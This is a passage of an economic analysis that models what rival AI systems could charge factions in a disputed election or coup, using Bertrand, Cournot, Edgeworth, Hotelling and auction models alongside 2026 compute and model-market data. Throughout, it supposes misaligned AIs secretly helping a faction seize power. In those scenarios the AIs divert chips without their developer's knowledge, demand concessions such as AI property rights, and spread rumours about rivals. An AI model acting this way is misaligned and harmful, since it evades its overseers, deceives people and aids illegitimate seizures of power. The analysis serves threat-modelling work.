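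The same argument works in reverse for a faction, which is buying instead of selling. Bulow and Klemperer note that a buyer who makes suppliers compete will pay lower prices on average than one who negotiates with fewer of them. Suppose help is worth 40 to the government and an AI's reservation price is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40. If the government faces one AI and has all the bargaining power, it should offer 20 and refuse to go higher. The AI accepts half the time, so the government gains 10 on average. If the government faces two AIs and has no bargaining power, it lets them bid the price down until one drops out. It then pays the higher of their reservation prices, about 26.7 on average, and gains about 13.3.

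If the two AIs are so similar that they always have the same reservation price, the government pays exactly that price. That price averages 20, so the government's gain rises to 20. Bertrand's result is thus the limiting case, in which the sellers are so similar that the buyer gets the whole surplus without knowing in advance what they would accept.

An extra bidder is worth this much only if it is serious. In Bulow and Klemperer's example, a second bidder must be at least 75% likely to be serious before it is worth as much as the power to set a minimum price. The same threshold applies to the government and its second AI. Developers train many models to refuse to help with violence or illegal seizures of power. A model that will probably refuse at any price does little to lower the price of one that would help, so a faction with access to a dozen capable models could still have only one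 serious bidder.

The theorem also implies that sellers should refuse deals that shut out other bidders. In 1993 Paramount, an American film company, agreed to sell itself to Viacom although it knew that a third company, QVC, wanted to bid. The terms gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and a $100 million fee if anyone else bought the company. The boards claimed that keeping others out had won a higher price, but the Delaware courts sided with QVC, and Bulow and Klemperer's analysis supports the courts' decision. An AI might likewise offer the government a discount for not talking to any other AI. Under the theorem's assumptions, the government should refuse, since an AI would have little reason to offer the discount unless it expected competition to lower its price even further.

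In later work, Bulow and Klemperer note that auctions are inefficient when entry is costly, and that dealing with bidders one at a time can then be more profitable for the seller. A faction that needed weeks to test each AI before taking its bid seriously might reasonably start with one and use the others as a threat. The strength of that threat may depend on how many others there are. *A Comparison of Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations* describes an experiment in which a buyer played sellers with private costs off against one another. With four sellers, prices were statistically indistinguishable from those in a sealed-bid auction, but with two they were higher than in the auction. A faction with only two AIs to choose from would therefore do well to ask for sealed offers.

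### What happens when a borrower finds a second lender?

The World Bank attaches conditions to many of its loans, such as cutting a budget deficit, privatising state companies or fighting corruption. A government that dislikes these reforms is in effect giving the Bank something in exchange for the loan when it accepts them. When China began lending on a large scale without asking for such reforms, many African governments gained an alternative. Their dealings with the World Bank offer some evidence of how a second lender affects the first one's terms.

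Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that they received 15% fewer World Bank conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. This fits the prediction that the Bank would ask for fewer reforms to avoid losing borrowers who could replace its money with China's. The opposite was also possible, because the Bank might ask for more reforms if Chinese money came on top of its own loans and threatened to overload a country with debt. Better-off borrowers also received fewer conditions when they got more aid from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, but only until about 2000.

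The comparison with established donors supports the competitive explanation. Aid from members of the Development Assistance Committee, a group of mainly Western donor countries, rarely affected the World Bank's conditions, and where it did, the Bank imposed more of them. These countries can use their considerable influence at the Bank to press for reform, so their money doesn't help a borrower avoid the Bank's demands. By the same logic, a second AI that wanted the same concessions as the first and acted in concert with it would do little to reduce what a faction had to concede.

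The number of conditions is only a rough measure of price. Conditions partly protect the World Bank's money, so a lender that drops some of them may be taking on more risk as well as giving up an advantage. New donors also get paid in other ways, often by requiring borrowers to give contracts to companies from the donor's country or by taking natural resources as collateral (Hernandez 2015, the working-paper version). A borrower that avoids an anti-corruption programme by pledging its copper may not be paying less overall. China's effect is also harder to isolate because the average number of World Bank conditions per project had been falling since about 2000, perhaps partly due to the Bank's turn to longer-term institutional reform.

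A second lender doesn't always give the borrower a free choice. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion deal with China that exchanged mining rights for infrastructure. The deal was worth at least 90% of the country's annual output, and signing it would have disqualified the country from large-scale debt relief by the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and Western donors. The government cut the loan to $3 billion and withdrew the mines as collateral. The established lenders still had leverage because the country already owed them money and they could offer to forgive the debt. An AI that a faction already depended on might have similar leverage.

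Later studies disagree about whether the effect exists. *Assessing the Impact of Chinas Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* (Maroof 2020) questions whether a result from Africa applies elsewhere. *Negotiating over Transparency* (McLean) reports that Clarke and Dolan (2020) found no effect of Chinese aid on how strict the World Bank's conditions were. The 15% is therefore an unreliable measure of how far a second patron lowers the price.

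McLean suggests that a borrower's bargaining power depends on whether the World Bank believes it could really turn to China. That threat has little credibility from a government that has few Chinese projects or has opposed China's foreign policy. McLean finds that countries which share China's foreign policy preferences and receive more of its aid accept fewer conditions overall, and fewer of the kind that threaten a government's hold on power, such as reforms to make it more open or strengthen the courts. Governments close to China may also resist such reforms the most, so the pattern doesn't prove that the outside offer caused the better terms. But research that McLean reviews on the end of the Cold War supports the same explanation. After the Soviet Union collapsed and borrowers lost that alternative, Western donors set stricter conditions and enforced them better.

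Bertrand's model assumes this credibility, because its buyers always go to the cheaper seller and both sellers know it. A faction would have to establish that credibility, for example by giving the second AI some real work before negotiating with the first.

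## What if each AI can supply only a limited amount of help?

Undercutting is profitable in Bertrand's model because the AI that cuts its price can serve both factions at once. An AI that can serve only one faction gains nothing from a lower price, since it can't take on the extra customer. Developers can copy a model almost for free, but every running copy needs chips and electricity, so even software can supply only a limited amount of help at any one time.

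### How scarce is computing capacity?

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. To use it, somebody has to load those numbers into the memory of specialised chips, in a data centre with enough power to run and cool them. The chips can answer many requests at once, but beyond some point further requests have to wait. An AI planning a campaign, probing enemy networks and sifting intercepted messages around the clock might need thousands of copies running together.

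In late 2026 the big cloud companies were struggling to keep up with demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers used the new capacity almost as fast as it arrived, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's Sam Altman named memory, server assembly and data-centre capacity among the things that had held his company back at various times.

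Memory may be the tightest of these limits. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026), three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and the faster memory that AI chips need competes for the same production capacity. SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Electricity is a constraint too. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, named power supply and the grid among the bottlenecks.

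Some developers have had to ration their models. In March 2026 Anthropic began limiting use at busy times, and OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other work. In April the coding site GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* attributes all of this to demand growing faster than capacity. In March Google told even Meta, a very rich customer, that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026). Meta asked its employees to use less AI and moved some of the work to a model of its own.

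The shortage may not last as long as the memory makers expect. Altman has warned that several chipmakers are counting on orders from the same few customers (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*). Howell (2026) points to the risk of a later glut in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

A worldwide shortage also wouldn't necessarily leave a faction short of help. Its campaign might need only a small part of a large developer's capacity, and a developer that wanted to help could take chips away from other customers. Losing their business would raise the price of help but wouldn't cap the amount. But a misaligned AI that helps a faction without its developer's knowledge has only the capacity it can divert unnoticed, plus any chips the faction can provide. Rebel generals, for example, may lack the data centres that a government might control. Tight limits are therefore most plausible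 when an AI helps in secret and its customer has few chips.

Scarce chips don't necessarily make the AI richer, either. Broadband Breakfast reports that the cost of renting Nvidia's chips rose by about 48% within a few months in early 2026. If an AI has to rent its chips, their owner collects the increase and the AI's reservation price goes up. The AI gains from the scarcity only if it already controls capacity that its rivals can't get.

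### One AI for each faction

In another version of the disputed election, victory is still worth 100 to each faction, but A and B can each help only one side. A faction with one AI gains nothing from hiring the other except keeping it from its rival.

If the government hires A and the opposition hires B, each side has an even chance, worth 50. If the government hired B too, it would have 90 and the opposition 10. B is therefore worth 40 to each side, so they bid its price up to 40. The opposition could also try to take A from the government, so A costs 40 as well.

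Each AI then earns a rent of 35. Their combined rent is 70, which is what a single AI could earn by serving both factions, and each faction again ends with 10. The arrival of a second AI has only divided the rent between two owners. (If the government won both AIs and left one idle, that AI would save its costs of 5, and the combined rent would be 75.)

An ordinary market with two buyers and two sellers would be less predictable. Suppose two farmers each need one tractor and would pay up to 40 for it, and two dealers each have one to sell and would accept as little as 5. Neither farmer cares whether the other gets a tractor. A price of 5 could last, because both farmers can get a tractor without offering more. A price of 40 could last too, because each dealer can sell its only tractor without cutting the price. Any price in between is also possible, so the farmers and dealers would settle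 it by haggling.

The factions can't settle on 5, because at that price each would want to hire both AIs. The government could hire both for 10 and keep 80, compared with 45 if each side hired one. The opposition would have the same incentive. Because each faction wants to deny the other help, they don't face the uncertainty that the farmers and dealers do, and the outcome entirely favours the AIs.

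The rent disappears if there is a third AI, C, with room for one faction. To leave the opposition without an AI, a government that has A must outbid it for both B and C. That costs twice what the denial is worth, just as it did when two AIs each had room for both factions. Three AIs are also competing for two customers, and the one left out would accept anything above 5, so the price falls to 5.

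Here too, the opposition needs cash and time to answer the government's bids. Otherwise the government could hire all three AIs for as little as 15 and finish with 75.

The price depends on how much help the AIs can supply compared with how much the factions need, so the number of AIs alone can be misleading. If each faction needed the full output of five AIs to get any benefit, ten AIs would be just enough for both and could still charge as much as two did above. The price would start to fall only with an eleventh AI.

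### Prices that never settle

The AIs may also differ in how much help they can supply. In 1897 the Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth studied price competition in which one of the sellers can't supply the whole market. He concluded that the price might never settle.

Suppose A can serve both factions but B can serve only one. This example ignores any payments to refuse the other side. A can always ask 40 and wait for whichever faction B can't serve, which earns A a rent of 35. If B asks 30, A can do better by asking 29 and serving both factions, for a rent of 48. B then has no customers, so it cuts its price to 28, and A cuts its price to 27.

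A stops following when the price falls to 22.5. Serving both factions at that price would earn it 2 × (22.5 − 5) = 35, no more than it could earn from one faction at 40, so it goes back to 40. B can then ask 39 and still keep its customer, so it raises its price too. A undercuts it at 38, and the price starts to fall again.

Edgeworth's story has the weakness Fisher saw in Bertrand's, because each seller keeps assuming that the other will leave its price alone. Later economists removed it by letting each seller choose its price at random, so that the other can't reliably undercut it. The equilibrium then specifies how likely each seller is to ask each price. In this example, A asks 40 half the time and otherwise picks a price between 22.5 and 40, while B always picks one in that range. A earns 35 on average and B earns 17.5. Together they keep 52.5, three quarters of the original 70, even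 though they can serve three factions and only two are buying.

A has this power because the two factions can't both get help without it. If B also had enough capacity for both, either AI could serve them alone, and the price would be 5.

| Room for factions | Can the others serve both factions if the largest AI withdraws? | Price per faction | Combined rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI with room for two | No | 40 | 70 |
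| Two AIs with room for one each | No | 40 | 70 |
| One AI with room for two, another with room for one | No | 22.5 to 40 | 52.5 on average |
| Three AIs with room for one each | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Two AIs with room for two each | Yes | 5 | 0 |

A faction dealing with AIs of unequal size has good reason to watch the price, because it could pay almost twice as much as its enemy for the same help just by signing on a different day. It might also do better to spend money on giving B more chips than on bargaining with A, since both prices would fall to 5 if B could help one more faction.

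### Capacity first, prices second

Edgeworth took each seller's capacity as given, but David Kreps and José Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, let the sellers choose it. In their model, two sellers simultaneously decide how much capacity to build, see what the other has built, and then set their prices. Under certain assumptions about demand, they end up with exactly the quantities and price that Cournot predicted, even though they compete on price as in Bertrand's model.

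Two sellers first choose how much capacity to build, when capacity is expensive and slow to change, and then compete on price. If both had a lot of spare capacity, they would undercut each other until neither made a profit. Each foresees this and builds only as much as it can sell at a good price. Neither then has any reason to cut its price, because it would have nothing more to sell.

The market for AI help has a similar order of events. A developer can change its prices overnight, but it has to secure chips long in advance. By August 2026, memory makers had already settled much of the next year's allocation with customers, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). NVIDIA, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, took $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Its commitments to buy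 supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Even so, the model fits a misaligned AI badly in one respect, because the AI's developer chooses how many chips to buy, and buys them to serve businesses and ordinary users. The sellers in Kreps and Scheinkman's model limit their capacity because they expect to compete in the same market later, whereas a developer in 2026 has no reason to think about a future civil war. If the AIs have far more capacity than the two factions could use, Bertrand's model applies again and the price falls to 5.

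A limit on capacity protects an AI's price only if the AI can't easily lift it, for example because other customers have already paid for the remaining chips. If the AI were just holding capacity back, it would gain by releasing a little more once the bidding started and winning the other faction as well, and its rival would expect this. An AI might therefore earn more when its developer is short of capacity than when the developer has plenty.

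Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere raised a more general objection in their 1986 paper *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*. When the cheaper seller runs out, the model needs an assumption about which buyers are left for the more expensive one. Kreps and Scheinkman assume that the buyers who value the good most get the cheaper supply. The more expensive seller is left with the buyers who value the good least, so it gains little by raising its price.

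In the election, the cheaper AI's help might go to whichever faction arrives first. Suppose A is cheaper, and the government takes all of A's help and uses some of it for routine paperwork. The opposition then comes to B with its most urgent tasks still undone, and will pay a great deal for the first few hours of help. This gives B a good reason to raise its price, and prices no longer settle where Cournot predicted. Davidson and Deneckere found that under nearly any rule of this kind for allocating the cheaper seller's supply, sellers build more capacity than Cournot predicts and the outcome tends to be more competitive.

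Cournot's figures are therefore probably too high for AIs that can choose their own capacity and then compete on price. They could be too low if a chip shortage has left the AIs with less capacity than they would have chosen.

### How much rent survives in Cournot's model?

In Cournot competition, each seller decides how much to supply, and the price adjusts until buyers take all of it. To apply this to AI help, we no longer assume that a faction needs one fixed package. It can buy as many units of help as it likes, where a unit might be a thousand copies of an AI running for a month. Each further unit is worth less to the faction than the one before, because it gives the AI its most important tasks first.

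Suppose the price is 45 − 10*Q* when the AIs together supply *Q* units, and the reservation price is 5 per unit. A lone AI earns the most by supplying 2 units at a price of 25, which gives it a rent of 40.

When A and B supply one unit each, the price is still 25 and each earns 20. If A raises its supply to 1.1 units, the price drops to 24 and A earns 1.1 × 19 = 20.9. B, which still supplies one unit, earns 19. Their combined rent falls from 40 to 39.9, but A gains because B bears part of the loss from the lower price. B has the same reason to expand. Each stops expanding when the lower price would lose it more on the units it already sells than it would earn on the new ones.

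For *N* identical AIs, write the price as *a* − *bQ* and the reservation price as *c*. An AI that supplies *q* while the others together supply *R* earns

*q*(*a* − *c* − *bR* − *bq*).

This is largest when *a* − *c* − *bR* − 2*bq* = 0. Since all the AIs are alike, each supplies the same amount and *R* equals (*N* − 1)*q*. Substituting this gives

*q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*N* + 1)).

The price is then above the reservation price by (*a* − *c*)/(*N* + 1). Multiplying this margin by the total quantity gives a combined rent of *N*(*a* − *c*)²/(*b*(*N* + 1)²). A lone AI would earn (*a* − *c*)²/(4*b*), so *N* AIs keep a share of

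4*N*/(*N* + 1)²

of the lone AI's rent. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* cancel out, so the share depends only on the number of AIs.

| AIs | Units supplied | Price | Combined rent | Share of a lone AI's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 18.3 | 35.6 | 89% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 75% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 22.2 | 56% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 13.2 | 33% |

Adding a second AI eliminates all of the rent in Bertrand's model but only 11% of it in Cournot's. *N* is the number of AIs that decide separately how much to supply, so ten thousand copies of A that act as one count as a single seller. As *N* grows, each AI's own rent falls much faster than the total. With five AIs, the factions still give up more than half of the original rent, but each AI earns only about 4.4, a ninth of what a lone AI would earn. An AI deciding whether to risk exposure by approaching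 a faction would care about its own 4.4.

### What if more help always improves the odds?

These percentages depend on the example's assumption of straight-line demand. In a struggle for power, the value of help comes from its effect on the fighting, which depends on how much help the enemy has. The American economist Gordon Tullock gave a convenient way to describe this in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), a study of people who spend money to win a favour from government. In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a side that supplies two thirds of the effort wins two thirds of the time.

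Let the government buy *x* units of AI help and the opposition buy *y*, at a price *p* per unit, and suppose for now that nothing else affects the outcome. The government's result, on average, is

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *px*.

It keeps buying until one more unit would add no more to its prospects than the unit costs, which happens when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = *p*. The opposition does the same, and because the two are evenly matched, they buy equal amounts. The condition then becomes 25/*x* = *p*, so each buys 25/*p* units and spends 25.

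The price doesn't affect how much the factions spend or what they end up with. At a price of 10, each faction buys 2.5 units, and at a price of 5, each buys 5. Either way, they spend 50 in total, each has an even chance of winning, and each ends with 25.

The factions would save money if they could leave their orders unchanged when the price fell. If each bought 2.5 units at a price of 5, it would end with 37.5. But the government could then double its order to 5 units, win two thirds of the time and end with 41.7. The opposition would have to respond, and the two would keep adding help until they had spent the saving.

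The AIs are in the same kind of contest. Because the factions always spend 50, each AI's share of that 50 equals its share of all the help supplied. Supplying more increases its share but costs it 5 per unit. For *N* identical AIs, the same steps give a price of 5*N*/(*N* − 1) and a combined rent of 50/*N*.

| AIs | Price | Units of help bought | Factions' total spending | Combined rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
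| 2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 50 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 50 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 50 | 5.0 |

A lone AI would get the 50 however little it supplied, so it would sell a tiny amount at an enormous price and keep almost all the money. A second AI cuts the combined rent by half, compared with 11% under straight-line demand. Competition therefore reduces the AIs' rent more here, but the factions get none of the benefit, because the lost rent goes into the cost of running more copies and taking more risks. With ten AIs, 45 of the 50 goes to those costs, and the factions use almost twice as much AI help as with two.

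The formula is unrealistic in counting only AI help, because it makes a faction with a few minutes of help certain to beat a faction with none, whatever armies they have. Suppose instead that each side's own forces are worth as much as one unit of AI help, so that the government's chance of winning is (1 + *x*)/(2 + *x* + *y*). At any price below 25, each faction buys 25/*p* − 1 units, spends 25 − *p* on them, and ends with 25 + *p*.

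In this version, the factions do worse as help gets cheaper. At a price of 10, each buys 1.5 units, spends 15 and ends with 35. At a price of 5, each buys 4 units, spends 20 and ends with 30. A lone AI selling by the unit would ask about 11.2, which leaves each faction with 36.2. Two AIs competing as Cournot described would bring the price down to about 7.7 and leave each faction with 32.7. The lone AI's high price does some of the work of an arms-control treaty, because it makes both sides buy less. (A lone AI that could auction its help to one side would ask for much more, and the factions would lose this advantage.)

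The result was the reverse when each faction needed only one fixed package of help. A fall in the price from 40 to 5 then left each faction 35 better off, because neither had any use for a second package. Some kinds of help are limited in this way. Once an AI has found the weaknesses in a constitution, for example, a second search adds little. Hacking and propaganda are more open-ended, since each side can answer the other's efforts by running more copies. Two factions that want AI mainly for such work would gain little from finding another supplier, even one that charged only its costs.

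## How alike are rival AI models, and what can a distinctive one charge?

So far, A and B have given a faction equal help. Suppose instead that A is slightly better. If only the government had AI help, its chance of victory would be 0.90 with A and 0.85 with B. B can't go below its reservation price of 5, which would leave the government with 80. Hiring A at a price of 10 would also leave the government with 80, so A can charge just under 10 and keep a rent of about 5.

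If two AIs would accept the same amount, the more distinctive one can charge that reservation price plus whatever the buyer gains by choosing it over the next best supplier. If their reservation prices differ, the AI that offers the larger surplus, meaning the value of its help minus its reservation price, gets the work. Its rent is the difference between the two surpluses. A's help improves the government's prospects by 40 and B's by 35, and each would accept 5, so their surpluses are 35 and 30. If A's developer watched it so closely that it needed 12 to take the risk, A's surplus would fall to 28. The government would then hire B, the weaker AI, which could charge almost 7.

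The rule still holds when both factions buy. Suppose a faction with A beats a faction with B with probability 0.55. Each faction then gains 5 by having A instead of B, whichever AI its enemy has. A serves both for just under 10 each and earns about 10 in all, compared with 70 when it had no rival. Each faction ends with 40, 5 less than if B were as good as A.

Adding a dozen more AIs no better than B would not change A's rent. Adding one that raised the government's chance to 0.88 would cut A's rent from the government to 2. If the best alternative offered only 0.60, A could keep 30. A small edge may also matter more in a close contest than in a lopsided one, where the stronger side would probably win anyway.

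### When different AIs suit different buyers

A might be better for some work and B for other work. In 1929 the American economist Harold Hotelling studied this kind of difference by imagining two shops on a street that sell the same thing. A buyer prefers the nearer shop but will walk further for a low enough price. Machado's lecture notes, *The Hotelling Model*, put the shops at the two ends of a street of length 1 and spread the buyers evenly between them. Travelling a distance *d* costs a buyer *td*², where *t* measures how much buyers dislike distance.

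For AI help, the street could run from hacking at A's end to propaganda at B's, and a faction's position would be the mix of work it needs. If A asks *p*₁ and B asks *p*₂, a faction at distance *x* from A is indifferent between them when

*p*₁ + *tx*² = *p*₂ + *t*(1 − *x*)², which means *x* = 1/2 + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/(2*t*).

Everyone nearer to A than this point hires A, so *x* is also A's share of the buyers. With a reservation price of *c*, A earns (*p*₁ − *c*)*x*, which is largest when *p*₁ = (*p*₂ + *c* + *t*)/2. B faces the same problem, so both ask the same price, and the equation becomes

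*p* = *c* + *t*.

The price equals cost plus the cost of distance. When *t* is 0, buyers don't care which AI they get, and Bertrand's result returns.

The election has only two buyers, but the street can also represent the AIs' uncertainty about what mix of work each faction needs. Suppose the AIs think every position is equally likely. If *t* is 10, both AIs ask a price of 15, and whichever one a faction hires earns a rent of 10 from it. Together, the two AIs earn 20 in rent from the two factions.

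The two AIs would earn less if they knew each faction's position and could quote each a separate price. A faction at A's end would still pay 15, because B is 10 worse for it. But a faction a quarter of the way along would pay 10, and one in the middle would pay only 5. The average rent per faction would fall from 10 to 5. An AI that doesn't know each faction's position has to offer any price cut even to factions that would have hired it anyway, so it is reluctant to cut. A faction could therefore gain by telling both AIs what it needs, although an AI that also serves the enemy might pass the information on.

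Machado shows that if the shops can choose where to stand before they set prices, they move to opposite ends of the street, because distance softens competition. An AI that could choose its own skills might specialise for the same reason. In practice, developers choose what to train, and many of them want the same customers, which probably makes their models more alike than they would be if the AIs chose.

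Prices fall as more sellers enter because each has closer rivals. In lecture notes from MIT (2014), *n* sellers are spaced evenly around a circle and each charges *c* + *t*/*n*, where *c* is the cost of supplying one unit and *t* is the buyer's travel cost per unit of distance. If *c* is 5 and *t* is 20, two AIs each charge 15, four charge 10 and ten charge 7.

Economists who study real markets often use a logit model, which does without the street. Each buyer's opinion of each seller contains a random element, so a seller that raises its price loses some of its customers but not all of them. In *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition* (2017), the margin between price and cost for equal sellers is

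1/(*β*(1 − *s*)).

Here *s* is each seller's share of the buyers, or the chance that a given faction hires it, and *β* measures how strongly buyers react to price. If *β* is 0.25, an AI that raises its price by 1 unit cuts its odds of winning a customer by about 22%.

If a faction is certain to hire either A or B, *s* is one half, the margin is 8 and the price is 13. If A asked for 1 more, it would gain half a unit on average, because it gets the work half the time. But its chance of getting the work would fall by about one sixteenth, and losing one sixteenth of the margin of 8 is a loss of half a unit, so A would gain nothing by raising its price.

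With *N* equal AIs, the margin is *N*/(*β*(*N* − 1)). It is 4.4 with ten AIs and stays above 4 however many there are. Each new AI might suit some faction far better than the others do, so the AI that suits a faction best never has a perfect substitute.

Perloff and Salop (1985), in *Equilibrium with Product Differentiation*, worked out when a margin of this kind survives. If there is a limit to how much any buyer could value a product, then with enough sellers most buyers find two they like almost equally, and the margin disappears. Without such a limit, it may last. Help in the election can't be worth more than winning it, so a limit exists, but it might matter only with a huge number of AIs. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, found that when buyers' tastes follow a bell curve, going from 10 sellers to 1,000 only halves the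 margin.

### When the AIs want different amounts

The AIs could also offer identical help but have different reservation prices. Suppose *N* of them have reservation prices that are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and they bid the price down until only one is left. On average, *N* such values divide the range into *N* + 1 equal gaps. The lowest is then 1/(*N* + 1) and the second-lowest 2/(*N* + 1). The winner gets the price at which its last rival dropped out, so its expected rent is

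1/(*N* + 1).

If reservation prices can lie anywhere between 0 and 40, as in the earlier comparison with Bulow and Klemperer's auctions, the winner earns 13.3 on average against one rival and 4 against eight. If they all lie between 5 and 15, the winner earns 3.3 on average against one rival and 1 against eight.

So how much a faction gains from more suppliers depends on what makes the suppliers different. In the table, 100% is the rent from each faction when there are two AIs.

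| AIs | Evenly spaced around a circle | Logit | Different reservation prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 20% | 56% | 27% |
| 100 | 2% | 51% | 3% |

### What would make a faction prefer one AI?

Rival models differ most obviously in skill, but a faction needs particular skills. A model that leads in mathematics is worth little extra to a general who needs to find gaps in an air-defence network.

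Trust could matter as much. Suppose B is as capable as A, but the government thinks there is one chance in ten that B will secretly work for the opposition. If it does, the government's chance of winning is 0.1 instead of 0.9. The suspicion lowers the value of B's help by 8, so A, which the government trusts completely, can charge 8 more for the same work. A would earn the extra 8 even if the suspicion were unfounded, so it has a reason to spread rumours about B.

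A model's country of origin also affects trust. A foreign developer's government might order it to cut off a faction's service or hand over what the faction has typed. The faction could avoid both risks by running an open model itself, since the developer of an open model publishes its trained weights for anyone with enough chips to use. An open model might therefore be worth more to a faction than to an ordinary business with the same tasks.

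Finally, an AI's aims may cost one side less to satisfy than the other. Say A and B are equally skilled, but A wants a law that lets AI systems own property, while B wants computing time. Passing the law would cost the opposition only 2, because it already has some sympathy for the idea, but would cost the government 12, because it would lose an important ally. Computing time that satisfies B costs either side 5. A can then win the opposition's business and demand concessions worth up to 3 more than the law, and B can charge the government almost 12, which gives it a rent of almost 7. Each AI can demand this extra amount because its customer would have to give up more to satisfy its rival.

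### How close are the leading models?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks the top score on an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and similar skills, compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. From about April 2024, other developers began to take the lead for short periods, usually by small margins. An exception was OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to work through a problem at length before answering, which raised the top score by about as much as GPT-4 had.

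Customers also switched models quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models, the ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of traffic, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

Human judges also find many models hard to separate. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) gives LM Arena scores for 53 widely used models. LM Arena is a public site that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In February 2026 the highest score was 1486 and the median was 1411. On the usual scale for such ratings, that 75-point gap means people would prefer the top model's answer to the median model's about 61% of the time. But these comparisons cover general text, and models with similar scores could still differ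 widely on a difficult specialised task such as breaking into a network.

By mid-2026 the leading developers had more competitors. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes eight days in which Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot all released models that challenged the leaders at lower prices. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and was competitive with it on coding tests. Moonshot planned to make its model, Kimi K3, open, but its size makes it expensive to run, so a faction with few chips might get little benefit from a free copy.

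A kingmaker's advantage over its rivals would therefore probably be small most of the time, with occasional larger leads that last for months. Rivals would have time to catch up during a year-long siege, but not during a coup that takes a weekend. Only the gap at the start of the coup would matter, so an AI that had just made a jump like o1's could charge a lot for its help.

### Do customers treat similar models as interchangeable?

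If customers saw models with similar scores as the same product, their prices would be close together. Demirer and colleagues found that they aren't. Their data came from OpenRouter's public pages and from the records of firms that use Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. At almost any given score, the most expensive models cost up to a hundred times as much as the cheapest. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same score, yet their share of OpenRouter's traffic only rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, and fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share consistently below 30%, which doesn't fit its own monthly figures.)

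Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations. The index may miss real differences in ability, or customers may value open models less because of their reputation, worries about privacy or weaker customer support. Either way, many buyers behaved as if a closed model was worth several times as much as an open one that did equally well on the tests, even though test scores alone would make the two look like near-perfect substitutes.

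OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and programming made up nearly half of its recent traffic. Governments and armies might weigh price and quality very differently. The index covered about half of the models, though these handled 87% of the traffic.

Open models also provide something close to a test of Bertrand's result, because any company with enough chips can host the same model and sell access to it. By late 2025, 14 open models on OpenRouter each had at least ten hosts. If a model's hosts were interchangeable, one that charged slightly more than the others would lose all its customers. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that raised its price by 10% lost only about 11% of its traffic. Prices for the same model also varied widely among hosts.

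Real differences in service may explain some of this. About 14% of hosts took more than five times as long as the fastest to start answering, and faster hosts tended to charge more. The estimate covers only what happened within days of a price change, and OpenRouter's software made some of the choices for its customers. Even so, it suggests that two copies of one model may not be equally useful to a faction if one runs in a slow or unreliable data centre.

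New releases are another way to see which models compete. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any use. Google's release of Gemini 2.0 Flash earlier that month seemed to bring in new use without taking much from any rival. Demirer and colleagues compared the 20 days before and after each release, so other events in those weeks could have affected the results. But if the pattern is real, a model's closest substitute is often an older model from the same developer, which has little reason to cut one model's price to take customers from the other.

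Lisk studied the same marketplace from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices rarely changed, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products by developer and by whether they were top-end, mid-range or cheap, and estimated how demand moved between products. When one product's price rose by 10%, demand for another product of the same type (open or closed) rose by about 1.3% on average, while demand for a product of the other type rose by less than 0.1%. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within each type than between the two types.

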